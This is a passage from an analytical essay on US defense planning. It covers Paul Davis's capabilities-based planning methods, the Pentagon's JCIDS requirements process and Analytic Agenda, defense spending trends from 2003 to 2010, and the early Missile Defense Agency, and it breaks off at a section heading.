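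An operational challenge describes a result that a commander must achieve. Aircraft and communications bandwidth are inputs, and a commander can't tell from a count of them whether the force can achieve that result. Stating the result also leaves room for competing ways to achieve it. If the requirement is to "suppress or avoid" enemy air defenses, a planner can compare bombing the radars with using stealthy aircraft or firing missiles from outside the defenses' range. Requiring more radar-hunting aircraft would fix the method before anyone had compared these alternatives.

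### Parts that must all work

Davis's name for the third and fourth steps is mission-system analysis. The planner treats everything a mission needs as one system and looks for components whose failure would make the whole mission fail. To halt an invasion early from the air, American forces must do four things:

- get themselves and their supplies to the region;
- establish command and surveillance;
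- suppress or avoid the enemy's air defenses;
- attack the moving army.

Succeeding at three of them achieves little if the fourth fails. There may be more than one way to achieve each. For example, forces can already be in the region, deploy on warning, or deploy very quickly once the war starts. Davis compares the resulting diagram to a success tree, the inverse of the fault trees that nuclear engineers use to trace how a reactor could fail.

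This breakdown can reveal needs that a count of divisions or aircraft would miss. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can advance 40 to 100 kilometers a day, so stopping it within 100 kilometers requires American command and surveillance to work almost from the first day. Earlier studies had found that organization and practice in working across the services often limited both. According to Davis, this is why the 2001 review ordered standing joint headquarters, which would already exist when a crisis began.

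The approach depends on being able to study one mission more or less separately from the rest of the war. Davis compares a mission to a software module that calculates the boiling point of water, which programmers can test at many pressures without running the larger program. He admits that the analogy is only approximate. Interactions between military operations may be few but still "subtle and crucial", and some large engineering projects have failed because of such interactions. Separate studies could also miss that two missions need the same tanker aircraft on the same day.

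For the fourth step, Davis uses exploratory analysis, which means running a model over a very large number of cases while changing many assumptions at once. Traditional sensitivity analysis usually changes one assumption at a time, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when, for example, warning time is short and the enemy is also fast. With exploratory analysis, the analyst learns which combinations of assumptions make an option succeed or fail, instead of getting a single score.

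Davis sketches such a map for a proposed joint strike force, a combined force able to deploy very quickly. One axis shows the day deployment begins, from before the war to after its start, and the other shows the enemy's strength. With existing forces, ground intervention almost always fails unless deployment begins well before the war, even against fairly small enemies. The new force could succeed in many cases where deployment begins only on the first day of the war. Davis shades these cases gray instead of white because success would still depend on competent allies, early use of warning or room to retreat. He judges the new force by how many additional wars it could cope with, and little of that benefit would appear in a standard scenario with generous warning.

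Running so many cases requires simple models, because large military simulations contain too many variables for anyone to explore them all systematically. In *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, Davis and Carrillo (1997) used a spreadsheet to cover many tens of thousands of cases. By 2002, an analyst with a personal computer could change any of about a dozen variables and see the effect at once. But Davis warns that simple models are "at best simple and at worst simplistic", so he wants analysts to check them against detailed simulations, war games and real data. The National Research Council committee recommended a similar mix of methods.

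### Halting an invasion within 100 kilometers

Davis's main worked example uses results from RAND's *Measuring Interdiction Capabilities in the Presence of Anti-Access Strategies*, a 2002 study of the Persian Gulf. In the scenario, an armored force invades, and the United States tries to stop it with aircraft and missiles alone. The outcome is measured by how far the invader gets. Davis suggests a goal of 100 kilometers, roughly the depth of Kuwait, but says the right figure is arguable.

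The distance depends on five variables, each of which takes two values in his chart:

- the invader's average speed, 35 or 70 kilometers a day;
- the number of armored vehicles the defenders must destroy before the invasion stops, 1,000 or 3,000;
- the time before they can attack because of enemy air defenses, one day or five;
- the number of vehicles each "shooter" destroys per day, four or eight;
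- the number of shooters available on the first day, 100 or 200.

A shooter is equivalent to one F-16 fighter, although the actual force would mix bombers, naval aircraft and missiles. Another twelve shooters arrive each day.

These variables replace dozens of more detailed ones. For example, 1,000 vehicles could represent a fifth of a large, poorly motivated army with five divisions, or half of a determined army with two divisions. The model therefore doesn't need to specify which army is attacking. Analysts assume a speed because they can't credibly calculate how much bombing slows an army.

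Davis reports that the defender meets the goal if the invader advances 35 kilometers a day, there are 1,000 vehicles to destroy, air defenses are suppressed within one day, and 100 shooters each destroy four vehicles a day. With these numbers, the invader covers 35 kilometers on the first day without being attacked. The shooters then destroy 400 vehicles a day and need two and a half days to reach 1,000. After three and a half days the invader has covered about 122 kilometers.

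The reinforcements shorten this somewhat. Let *N* be the initial number of shooters, *R* the number arriving per day, *k* the kills per shooter per day, *S* the days lost to air defenses, *Z* the vehicles to destroy and *V* the invader's speed. If reinforcements arrive steadily, the invasion stops at the time *T* that satisfies

*k* × [*N*(*T* − *S*) + *R*(*T*² − *S*²)/2] = *Z*

and the invader has then traveled *V* × *T*. For Davis's combination, *T* is about three days and the distance about 105 kilometers. So it meets the 100-kilometer goal only roughly, with no margin for error.

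The same formula gives the effect of changing one variable while leaving the others alone.

| Case | Distance before the halt |
|---|---|
| Davis's favorable combination | 105 km |
| 200 shooters instead of 100 | 75 km |
| Eight kills per shooter a day instead of four | 72 km |
| 3,000 vehicles to destroy instead of 1,000 | 218 km |
| Advance of 70 km a day instead of 35 | 211 km |
| Air defenses suppressed in five days instead of one | 227 km |

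The last three changes have similar effects but need different remedies. More firepower is enough against the larger army, which 200 shooters destroying eight vehicles a day each can stop after about 94 kilometers. The same firepower can't make up for a five-day delay, because the invader has gone 175 kilometers before anyone attacks him. An invader moving at 70 kilometers a day leaves the defenders about ten hours between the end of the first day and the 100-kilometer line, and even the stronger force stops him only after about 111 kilometers. In those two cases the defenders have to start sooner or slow the advance.

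Davis calls the goal feasible but challenging. He says that good options would have to use forces already in the region, standing headquarters, weapons fired from beyond the range of air defenses, small guided bombs that let each aircraft hit more targets, and early strikes on roads and bridges. But a plan that names no enemy can still assume a great deal about him. Davis's analysis applies only to armored invasions in the deserts of Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. He notes that some of its variables would change for Korea, and most of them would be irrelevant against guerrillas in a city.

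### Spending the next billion dollars

Planners can use exploratory analysis to see what an additional capability would achieve, but it doesn't settle how much of it to buy. Davis treats that as a separate question and discusses it only briefly. For example, the Pentagon keeps enough capacity to drop a brigade by parachute, but not a division. It had trouble finding circumstances in which a larger drop would make sense, and the extra capacity would have been expensive.

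Davis rejects setting spending by multiplying the probability of each war by its consequences, since some wars are unlikely because American forces deter them. If the Pentagon cut those forces because such a war was unlikely, the war could become more likely.

He instead uses a scorecard, which gives each option a score from 0 to 10 in four categories and the existing force a 5 in each. The first two categories are effectiveness in two classes of conflict, labeled only A and B. The third, force management, covers the strain on people and units, and the fourth covers reassuring allies and discouraging enemies. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4, so half the total depends on something other than fighting wars. All the scores and costs are invented for illustration. The last column of the table is a recalculation of his results.

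| Option | A (1/3) | B (1/6) | Force management (1/4) | Allies and deterrence (1/4) | Overall | Cost ($ billion) | Overall score ÷ cost | Gain over 5 ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-bomb package | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.05 | 123 | 23 |
| Standing joint headquarters | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 0.25 | 27 | 7.0 |
| Support for independent brigades | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.1 | 0.30 | 24 | 6.9 |
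| Extra F-22 squadron | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 0.60 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Command and surveillance package 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.4 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Command and surveillance package 2 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7.0 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.0 |

The small bombs and the extra F-22 squadron have identical scores in every category, but the squadron costs twelve times as much and ranks fourth. The three options above it cost $0.60 billion together, the same as the squadron alone. Davis adds that the result depends on what the United States already has. If it had no F-22s, the first squadrons might be exceptionally valuable.

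Davis divides each option's overall score by its cost, which wrongly credits the option with the 5 points that the existing force already provides. Under that formula, a program that achieved nothing and cost $10 million would have a ratio of 500, higher than any option on the list. His text suggests that he had a better measure in mind, since he gives a ratio of zero to a candidate that accomplishes nothing except saving money. Dividing only the gain over 5 by the cost fixes the problem and leaves the order of the six options unchanged.

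On the corrected ratio, however, the headquarters' lead over the brigades nearly disappears. Moving a single percentage point of weight from Class A to Class B conflicts puts the brigades ahead. If a planner thinks Class B conflicts matter more and swaps the weights of the two classes, the brigades rise to 8.1 points per billion dollars while the headquarters stays at 7.0. On Davis's original ratio, the headquarters would still lead after the same swap, by about 27 to 25.

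The case for the small bombs is much stronger, because they rank first however the planner divides the weight between the two classes of war. The same three options always make up the top three. Davis doesn't expect people to agree on the weights, so he hopes to use scorecards to find purchases like these, which rank highly under any reasonable set of weights.

### Where the weights come from

The procedure does not supply the weights. An analyst can calculate how many kilometers an invader would advance, but not how many kilometers are worth conceding to give tired soldiers a longer rest between deployments. Davis says that there is no rigorous way to make such comparisons and that top officials have to decide.

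He recommends running the scorecard from about three points of view, such as those of someone who cares most about readiness for current conflicts, someone who would replace aging equipment before modernizing it, and someone who would give up some of that replacement to get new kinds of forces sooner. If an inexpensive option does well on all three, it becomes "embarrassing" to leave it out. His past examples are large purchases of guided weapons and spare parts for transport aircraft. Such items had gone unfunded because they seemed mundane or because they served several organizations and were nobody's favorite.

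Davis would sometimes skip the scorecard altogether. When successive secretaries of defense funded the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force around 1980, nobody made a detailed formal comparison. Davis thinks one would have created opportunities for "mischief". Opponents could have produced model runs in which moving two or three divisions away from Europe caused NATO to lose a war there. The Secretary's office thought this implausible, since NATO had the equivalent of roughly forty divisions and the United States had almost nothing in the Gulf. Davis was a participant and obviously favored the decision, but his story is still a reason to be careful with scorecards, because people who control the inputs can often get the answer they want. He says success may depend on an objective and powerful organization that "owns the analytic typewriter".

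The National Research Council committee wanted leaders to say at the start which risks they would tolerate, then revise those judgments as the analysis came in. It found that in the older process, people at lower levels usually made these judgments, and they often spent heavily to reduce some risks while ignoring others.

A decade later, Davis surveyed his colleagues' methods and his own in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). By then he was recommending separate results for each perspective, without a single set of weights. In his illustration, the most expensive of three options looks well worth the money from one perspective and adds nothing from the other. Separate results show this disagreement, which an average would hide, but an official still has to resolve it.

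### Wars that nobody listed

The procedure also can't test forces against a danger nobody has put into it. Davis's list of fifteen scenarios includes an American invasion to change a hostile regime, but not the occupation that might follow. Running the halt model more times could not have filled that gap, because the model has no variable for an angry population.

It could still produce surprises within its limits. The RAND review describes a technique called scenario discovery, in which a computer tests a plan against many possible futures and then looks for the conditions that most failures share. In one study of water management, about three-quarters of the failures fell into two regions defined by population growth, the amount of water people would conserve anyway, and the cost of using water more efficiently. In one region, the population grew quickly and people conserved little. In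 the other, growth was slow and conservation high, so the plan spent money unnecessarily. Analysts might never have thought to list these two futures, but the computer could find them only by combining variables the analysts had chosen.

Davis also changed his mind, at least partly, about shortening the list of scenarios. In 2002 he considered sorting thirty scenarios into three groups and testing forces against one from each. He rejected this as too simple, because the groups would depend on the objectives and options under study. By 2012 he thought exploratory analysis could often identify a small "spanning set" of cases, chosen so that a force able to handle them could probably handle the rest.

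A study of rapid long-range strikes with conventional weapons produced a spanning set of test cases. One case tested how quickly the United States could respond, another how well it could find moving targets, and another whether it could destroy deeply buried facilities. These cases are more varied than the old two-war standard and easier for a large organization to use than a million model runs. But planners may forget that the set is valid only for the range of possibilities that analysts explored. If they keep using it after that range has changed, they are back to planning against point scenarios.

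Other refinements allow for things the analysis leaves out. In the 2012 review, Davis uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know which model is right, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. One response is to build later changes into the plan. In his example, from research on climate change, a crash program to cut pollution does well only if the economy grows quickly and emissions wouldn't fall much relative to growth without it. A "safety valve" strategy starts with the same effort but relaxes the timetable if costs run too high, and it gives reasonable results in almost all the futures the analysts examined. Planners have to decide in advance which signals to watch for and how to respond to them.

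This doesn't help with a shock that gives none of the signals planners chose to watch. The RAND review lists the fall of the shah of Iran, the Soviet collapse, the invasion of Kuwait and the September 11 attacks as past examples. Planners would have called each of these unlikely, but some shock of this kind is very likely to occur. Davis advises keeping reserves, continuing research and development, and building organizations that can adapt quickly to events they did not anticipate. He offers no formula for how much to spend on these measures.

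The review is mostly a description of RAND's methods by one of the people who developed them, and it contains few tests of whether forces planned this way later did better. It also describes problems with the Pentagon's first attempts at capabilities-based planning. Officials refused to discuss scenarios involving specific adversaries, and they often never made the choices needed to keep their plans within the budget.

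## The Pentagon's capabilities process and its budget, 2003–2010

Donald Rumsfeld's main complaint about how the Pentagon chose weapons was that the services brought their plans together too late. Each service worked out its own needs and tested them in its own scenarios, which often left out what the other services would contribute. The Secretary's office then had to fit the results into one budget. *Capabilities-Based Planning* (Walker, 2005) quotes Rumsfeld calling this "a train wreck" that recurred every year. Stephen Walker, an Army colonel, wrote the paper as a student at the Army War College while the Pentagon was still introducing a replacement for the old process.

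In March 2003 Rumsfeld asked Pete Aldridge, his under secretary for acquisition, to lead the Joint Defense Capabilities Study, usually called the Aldridge study. Aldridge's team thought the old process had suited a single dominant enemy whose forces planners could predict years ahead. They wanted the Secretary to make the main choices early, before the services had committed themselves, and they proposed a new annual cycle:

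1. The Secretary issues strategic guidance after consulting a council that includes the combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run military operations in a region or a specialized field.
2. Planners from across the department compare the abilities the forces need with the abilities they have.
3. The Secretary turns the results into instructions on what to buy, with costs that fit the money available.
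4. The services write their budgets, and the Secretary's staff grades them on how well they followed the instructions.

Rumsfeld ordered the change in October 2003, before the team had published its report. But his instructions could cover only part of the budget. The team acknowledged that the Pentagon left "the vast majority" of the defense program to the services and agencies.

Walker saw the reform as a return to 1961, when Robert McNamara set up a budgeting system meant to compare whole forces by what they could achieve. McNamara's staff compared nuclear forces by the damage the United States would inflict and suffer with each, and he canceled major programs over the objections of the service chiefs. Davis also traces the bounding threat to McNamara, so an interest in capabilities had coexisted with a fixed enemy in the Pentagon before.

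### Capabilities without a definition

The Pentagon reorganized much of its planning around capabilities-based planning without defining it, and in 2007 there was still no official definition. People used the phrase for at least four ideas:

- prepare for a wider range of missions;
- plan for the armed forces as a whole, instead of service by service;
- compare choices by the risk that each would leave the country facing;
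- consider changes in training, organization and tactics as well as new equipment.

These are sensible ideas, and none of them conflicts with Davis's view that planners can go on studying named enemies.

Officials also used the word "capability" inconsistently. It could mean a result, such as halting a tank column, a task, such as bombing the column, or the aircraft that would do the bombing. In 2004 they agreed on a definition that covered the ability to achieve a desired effect, along with standards, conditions, means, ways and tasks, but it was too abstract to help anyone decide what to buy.

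The Pentagon also had trouble sorting its budget by capability. In January 2004 John Roth, an official for the comptroller, proposed a framework, based on the four risks in the 2001 review, that would count each dollar "once and only once". But a Predator drone can both watch a target and fire a missile at it, so any rule for dividing its cost between surveillance and attack is arbitrary. Walker reported that the definitions needed for Roth's framework did not yet exist, and that the joint and service task lists together contained about 1,700 tasks.

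In 2004 the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, objected that the Pentagon's multiyear spending plan had no link to capabilities or to the four risks. The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to add such a link to the plan and would use separate tools. As a result, members of Congress couldn't look up how much the country was spending on a capability such as keeping ports open under missile attack. The Secretary had much the same difficulty, which made it hard to do what Davis had proposed and choose among capabilities within a budget.

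### From a claimed gap to an approved requirement

The Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the procedure for approving requirements, took effect in June 2003. Under JCIDS, a sponsor listed the tasks that forces would have to perform and the standards for each. It compared this list with what current and planned forces could do to identify gaps and areas of excess, then looked for ways to close each gap. The sponsor was supposed to propose new equipment only if it could find no other solution, such as a change in training or organization.

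GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) illustrates the later stages with a Navy proposal for a fast ship to carry military units and supplies within a theater of war, into shallow and remote areas. Under the rules, a proposal's sponsor first described the gap in capabilities in an initial capabilities document, which also ranked possible solutions. A "gatekeeper" on the Joint Staff then decided how much scrutiny the proposal needed and sent it to one of the functional capabilities boards, each of which covered a field such as intelligence. If the proposal could lead to a major weapons program, it then went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which advised on military requirements.

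Once the council validates the gap, the sponsor can compare alternatives and choose a concept. It then writes a second document, the capability development document, which defines the chosen system and the performance it must achieve. The Navy's ship had reached this stage when the command responsible for special forces asked for it to be able to land the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, on its deck. The Navy would have had to redesign the ship extensively, and the forces waiting for it would have received it several years later.

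The council agreed that the special forces' requirement was valid but approved the ship without it, and asked for a study of how to meet the need later. The Navy could now seek permission to begin full development, and would write a third document before production.

This was probably sensible, since a simpler ship soon may be worth more than a better one much later. But the council was choosing between features of one ship, and didn't consider whether the Navy should spend the money on something else. JCIDS officials told GAO that this was typical, because they set priorities only within individual proposals and never across different fields.

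### Who proposed and who approved

GAO examined 90 initial proposals, submitted between July 2003 and May 2008, that were important enough to go to the council. The services had sponsored 60 of them, combatant commands 12, the Joint Staff 8, other defense agencies 7, and the functional boards 3. Rumsfeld had introduced the system to make planning less dependent on the services, but they still sponsored two-thirds of these proposals.

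For approvals, GAO used a larger sample of 203 proposals, which included documents from the second stage. The council had validated 140, another 57 were still under review, and 6 were inactive because their sponsors had not resubmitted them. GAO listed no outright rejections. An approval rate near 100 percent slightly exaggerates how lenient the process was, because reviewers sent some proposals back for more analysis or technical changes. But they apparently almost never turned one down because other purchases were more important to the country.

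Approval took an average of 319 days for an initial proposal and 242 for a second-stage document. GAO noted that the average time fell from about nine and a half months in 2003–2005 to about eight in 2006–2008. However, these averages leave out the 57 proposals still under review. The initial proposals among them had already waited an average of 433 days, and the second-stage documents 476. A sponsor could also spend a year or more on its own assessment before submitting anything. In October 2008, the Defense Business Board (2008), a panel that advises the Pentagon on management, called the process "neither effective nor adequate" for dealing with joint problems in time.

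The services dominated the process because they had most of the money and analysts. Army and Air Force officials told GAO they had several hundred people working on capabilities, while most functional boards had a dozen or fewer. The assessment behind one proposal could cost several million dollars and take several years of staff time. Combatant commands could list their most urgent needs each year, but those needs seldom became JCIDS proposals. A command usually had to find a service willing to support its request.

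Walker had compared the combatant commanders to Wal-Mart's customers, whose wishes determine what the company stocks. Unlike those customers, who spend their own money, the commanders had to rely on the services to pay. Only the Secretary could settle a dispute between services over their budgets. Even officers working on the Joint Staff depended on their own services for promotion.

The commanders and the services also planned for different needs. Commanders wanted to be able to carry out existing war plans with the forces available, while service planners studied possible wars many years away and tended to ask for the next generation of a weapon. Both needs are legitimate, and GAO acknowledged that officials had no agreed criteria for weighing one against the other. It described one success, in which a functional board noticed that a landing system the Navy wanted for its carriers could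 also meet an Air Force need. It also described a failure, in which the Army signed a separate contract for its own drone, the Warrior, with the company that made the Air Force's similar Predator.

GAO recommended a proper method for setting priorities and more resources for the boards and commands. The Pentagon broadly agreed but considered its existing processes and resources sufficient. In 2009, Congress passed a law requiring the council to make sure sponsors considered trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance. GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems* (2011), which examined the requirements the council reviewed in fiscal 2010, still reported "missed trade-off opportunities".

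### The Analytic Agenda

To compare proposals from different services, officials needed to test them in the same hypothetical wars. In 2002 the Pentagon began the Analytic Agenda, a collection of scenarios and data for all the services to use. Michael Fitzsimmons tells its history in a 2019 monograph for the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. He had worked on it as a staff member and consultant, and he interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials.

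The Agenda's founders wanted to correct three faults. The services used separate assumptions, most requirements came from one pair of hypothetical wars against Iraq and North Korea, and senior leaders had little part in choosing scenarios. Under the new system, the Secretary's policy office described each war and its main assumptions. The Joint Staff wrote a plan for fighting it and listed the forces, while the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied information about the enemy. A separate analysis office then turned this into data detailed enough for computer simulations.

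As Davis had foreseen, studying a few wars in detail soon conflicted with studying many wars roughly. After the launch, analysts spent longer than they expected on a few large conventional wars. The first scenarios included alternative values for important variables, but the policy office dropped these in 2005, partly because analysts were not using them and partly to shorten the documents. Some participants considered this an admission of defeat. The Pentagon later added many smaller operations, which made its set of wars much more varied than in the 1990s, but it no longer systematically varied conditions within each war, which was central to Davis's method.

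Because so many organizations had to agree on a scenario, they often avoided difficult choices. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the scenario might give some of it to each. Even if planners thought a swarm of drones was the best way to attack a target, they had to choose another method if existing doctrine didn't cover swarms. A service could hardly use such a scenario to show that an unfamiliar weapon would be valuable.

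By some accounts, the Agenda had its greatest influence around 2009 and 2010. At that time it included three alternative futures, each with a different mix of wars and smaller operations over about a decade. These became the basis for the force planning construct in the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review.

In 2011 Christine Fox, head of the Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office, stopped its production of the most detailed data sets and disbanded its team for analyzing whole campaigns. She wanted to use her staff elsewhere, and she thought the models had become so complicated that even the people running them could not fully understand the results. Many officials believed the services were using this complexity to justify programs they already favored. The Agenda's founders had created shared data partly to prevent that.

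That year the Pentagon also had to decide how to absorb budget cuts of more than $400 billion over ten years. Leaders had to choose which missions and forces to keep, and the scenarios were supposed to support that kind of choice. The Joint Staff and Fox's office prepared competing analyses, but both used current operations and war plans instead, even though they had helped produce the scenarios. Leon Panetta, who had become Secretary of Defense that summer, issued planning guidance that no longer mentioned the scenarios.

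Fitzsimmons asks how much the scenarios influenced the resulting strategy and budget, and answers "not much". By early 2018 one official thought the enterprise had "completely unraveled". Fitzsimmons concludes that scenario planning fell short of its promise as a basis for strategy, although the detailed data did help officials develop particular programs. In his view, senior officials reach strategic decisions by argument and bargaining, and a slow process that produces thick data sets doesn't suit them. His account of 2011 is persuasive because conditions then were so favorable to scenario planning. The Pentagon had the scenarios and urgently needed to choose, but its leaders still preferred to plan around the wars they were already fighting or had plans to fight.

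### Whether the approach raised spending

Critics say capabilities-based planning is ineffective and, more seriously, that it gives planners no clear point at which to stop buying. A planner who has to defeat a particular army can, at least in principle, stop once the force is strong enough. If the enemy could be anyone, the planner can always imagine a more dangerous one. Davis's requirement to plan within a budget was supposed to prevent this, but JCIDS had no effective way to enforce it.

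Carl Conetta, who criticized the growth in defense spending for the Project on Defense Alternatives, calculates in *An Undisciplined Defense* (2010) that the Pentagon's budget rose from $361.5 billion in 1998 to $696.5 billion in 2008, both in 2010 dollars. Without the cost of the wars, the 2008 figure was $503 billion, about 40 percent more than in 1998. From 1999 to 2010 the Pentagon received $2.15 trillion more than it would have if spending had stayed at the 1998 level, and the wars accounted for 52 percent of the increase. CSBA's *Looking Ahead to the FY 2011 Defense Budget* (2010) attributes 21 percent of all defense funding from 2000 to 2009 to Iraq and Afghanistan.

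That leaves about $1 trillion over twelve years that the wars don't explain. The figure depends on the starting year, because the budget was at its post-Cold War low in 1998 and almost any later budget looks high by comparison. It also includes growth that began three years before the 2001 review, while the Pentagon was still planning for Iraq and North Korea.

A large part of the increase went to people. For twenty years, the Pentagon had spent an average of about $73,200 on each person in uniform, in 2010 dollars. By 2010 that had risen 46 percent to about $107,000, while the number of people had changed little. *Shaping America's Future Military* (Gunzinger 2013) mentions "unchecked growth" in the cost of military health care. A method for choosing weapons doesn't explain the rising cost of soldiers' pay and medical care.

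Operations and maintenance grew too, from 31 percent of defense spending in 1989 to 41 percent in 2010, and much of the money went to contractors. Conetta thinks both parties wanted a smaller military after the Cold War but asked it to keep forces around the world, respond faster and prepare for more kinds of missions. This resembles the critics' argument, since the missions multiplied after the Soviet Union collapsed. But Conetta traces the change to the early 1990s, when the Pentagon was sizing its forces for two named enemies.

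### What the procurement money bought

If planning without an enemy raised costs, the effect should be easiest to see in procurement, the purchase of weapons and equipment. *What We Bought*, a Stimson Center study (Rumbaugh 2011), reports that procurement rose from $62.6 billion in fiscal 2001 to $135.8 billion in fiscal 2010. Much of the increase came from inflation and war funding. Without them, procurement rose 41 percent. War funding paid for 22 percent of procurement over the decade, including vehicles that the Army had not planned to buy.

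The clearest example of an expensive choice is the Air Force's F-22 fighter. Between 1981 and 1990, the Air Force bought 2,063 fighters of all types for $68 billion, adjusted for inflation. Between 2001 and 2010, it bought 220 for $38 billion, so the average price rose from about $33 million to about $173 million. But American designers conceived the F-22 to defeat Soviet aircraft and missiles, and planners chose it long before the Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning. Its cost is evidence of what can happen when a program continues after the enemy it was meant to fight has disappeared.

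The Army paid for weapons it never fielded. According to Rumbaugh, an Army review found that the service had spent at least $1 billion a year since 1996 on systems it later canceled. After 2001 it canceled programs including the Crusader artillery vehicle, the Comanche helicopter and Future Combat Systems, a planned set of new combat vehicles. Rumbaugh says the Army's new programs were underdeveloped and already unaffordable.

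Future Combat Systems fits the critics' case best, because it was part of the effort to transform the military for an uncertain future. But the Army was already thinking about its next generation of vehicles in 1999, when it began looking for an interim vehicle to use until they were ready. The waste also began at least five years before the 2001 review, so the review can't have caused all of it.

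After the cancellations, the Army spent heavily on improving what it had. In its fiscal 2001 budget, it planned to buy 140,309 of its newest rifles, and eleven years later it planned to buy 658,606. It originally wanted 392 heavy sniper rifles and bought 3,396. Some of these increases reflected real needs in two wars, but they also suggest that an official quantity can depend on how much money is available, even for something as simple as a rifle.

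Rumbaugh concludes that the services used the money to modernize their forces. Conetta is more critical because he thinks the Pentagon pursued better versions of old weapons, radically new systems, and equipment for counterinsurgency all at once, without choosing among them. They can both be right, since Rumbaugh doesn't try to judge whether the services bought the right things. Conetta's criticism fits GAO's finding that the JCIDS council approved proposals one at a time.

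GAO also compared the unpaid cost of the Pentagon's major weapons programs with the Pentagon's yearly funding for research, development and procurement. The last column of the table is calculated from GAO's figures, which are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Yearly funding ($ billion) | Cost still to pay ($ billion) | Cost ÷ funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 94 | 403 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 104 | 338 | 3.3 |
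| 2002 | 111 | 367 | 3.3 |
| 2003 | 137 | 716 | 5.2 |
| 2004 (JCIDS begins) | 148 | 780 | 5.3 |
| 2005 | 165 | 910 | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 157 | 998 | 6.4 |
| 2007 | 160 | 927 | 5.8 |

GAO used these figures to show, correctly, that the Pentagon was starting more programs than it could afford. They are much weaker evidence that JCIDS caused the problem, because the largest jump came between 2002 and 2003, before the new process could have had much effect. From 2003 to 2007, commitments grew by 29 percent and funding by 17 percent, so the overload got worse under JCIDS, but most of it existed when the process began. The new strategy may have encouraged the earlier jump, which followed the 2001 review, but defense spending would probably have risen after September 11 under any strategy.

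### Stable shares and the missing comparison

Gunzinger found that the Army, Navy and Air Force received roughly the same shares of the base budget, which excludes war costs, as they had since the end of the Cold War. Shares of the base procurement budget also remained fairly steady from the start of the decade, when the Navy received 37.4 percent and the Air Force 38.6 percent. If planners had really been comparing capabilities across the services, some of the money would probably have moved between them, especially as official strategy changed several times.

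The services' stable budget shares support Gunzinger's view that wars and budget cuts changed the military more than planning policy did. But the charge that planning without a named enemy raised spending could still be true, because shares can stay stable while the whole budget grows. If nobody can say how much spending is enough, giving every service a similar increase is an easy way to avoid an argument.

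The size of the force is better evidence against the charge. An endless list of possible enemies should produce demands for more units, but the 2010 review kept ten active Army divisions and eleven aircraft carriers, the same numbers as Aspin's 1993 plan. Aspin also planned for 346 ships, and in September 2010 the Navy had 288. The extra money went mostly to higher costs per person and per weapon. Critics could plausibly reply that planners without a particular opponent may keep asking for better equipment instead of more of it, but the F-22 suggests that planners with a particular opponent do so too.

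Nobody can know how much the Pentagon would have spent in the same decade if it had kept the two-war standard, and its earlier buildups offer only a rough comparison. Spending grew 57 percent between 1975 and 1985, when the Soviet Union was the main enemy and the United States was not fighting a large war. The base budget grew less than that from 1998 to 2008, but in 2008 it was still close to the $517 billion average of the Reagan years, even though the United States no longer faced an opponent as strong as the Soviet Union. Spending was high both with a named enemy and without one. Missile defense is a closer test of the critics' argument, because the Pentagon began building it without a fixed requirement for how much it needed.

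## Missile defense built without a fixed requirement, 2002–2026

In the 1990s, American officials disagreed about when a country other than Russia or China could hit the United States with a ballistic missile. A 1995 intelligence estimate concluded that none could do so within fifteen years. In July 1998, a commission under Donald Rumsfeld found that Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Libya could develop such missiles relatively quickly. A month later, North Korea fired a missile over Japan. In 1999, Congress made it national policy to deploy a defense against limited attacks as soon as the technology allowed.

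Nobody knew how many missiles the defense would face, how fast they would fly, or whether they would carry decoys. As Secretary of Defense, Rumsfeld applied the reasoning of the 2001 review to missile defense more literally than the Pentagon applied it anywhere else. He told the department to build what worked and improve it later, without first settling what the system had to defeat.

### The January 2002 direction

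On January 2, 2002, Rumsfeld created the Missile Defense Agency out of an existing organization and gave it a single program covering missiles of every range. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2022), which campaigns for missile defense, collected his memorandum and the papers officials wrote to prepare it. Rumsfeld exempted the program from the Pentagon's normal process for setting requirements, which JCIDS would replace the following year, and canceled the services' existing requirements documents for missile defense. The agency would set its own technical goals with advice from the services, and could accept weaker performance from one part of the system if another part made up for it.

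Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, had explained the choice to Rumsfeld in a note two months earlier.

| | Usual process | Missile defense from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The services and Joint Staff set firm requirements against a specified threat | The agency reports what it can provide against a variety of threats |
| Deployment | Allowed once the system meets the requirements | Allowed once senior officials judge the available capability worth having |
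| Cost and schedule | Standard reports on each major program | No standard reports until a part of the system becomes a major program |

The Missile Defense Agency could field equipment "in limited numbers when available" and improve it in stages called blocks. The agency argued in its February 2002 budget papers, *MDA RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002), that this would put the best technologies "in play" sooner. But Rumsfeld wanted production decisions to depend on performance in "credible testing", a condition that became important later, and he told the agency to stop work that gave unsatisfactory results.

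Several of his colleagues objected before he signed. The Joint Staff formally refused to agree to the exemption, and the Army wanted to keep the normal process in force. The Secretary of the Air Force supported faster development but thought the agency could be flexible and still work from approved requirements. Aldridge's staff recommended no changes, arguing that these suggestions would reduce the flexibility they wanted.

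The program was also freed from much of the usual oversight. *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (Government Executive, 2002) reported that the Pentagon's testing office would not supervise many of the agency's tests, and quoted Aldridge as wanting to spare the program "all the encumbrances of having so much oversight". POGO, a watchdog group, responded in *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* that the Pentagon was circumventing both testing and accountability. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, told Congress that a council of senior officials under the Deputy Secretary was instead reviewing the program's plans, test results and the threat, and that he had already met with it six times (Kadish, 2002). The council did supervise the program, but its members belonged to an administration already committed to deploying the system quickly.

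### What a requirement would have settled

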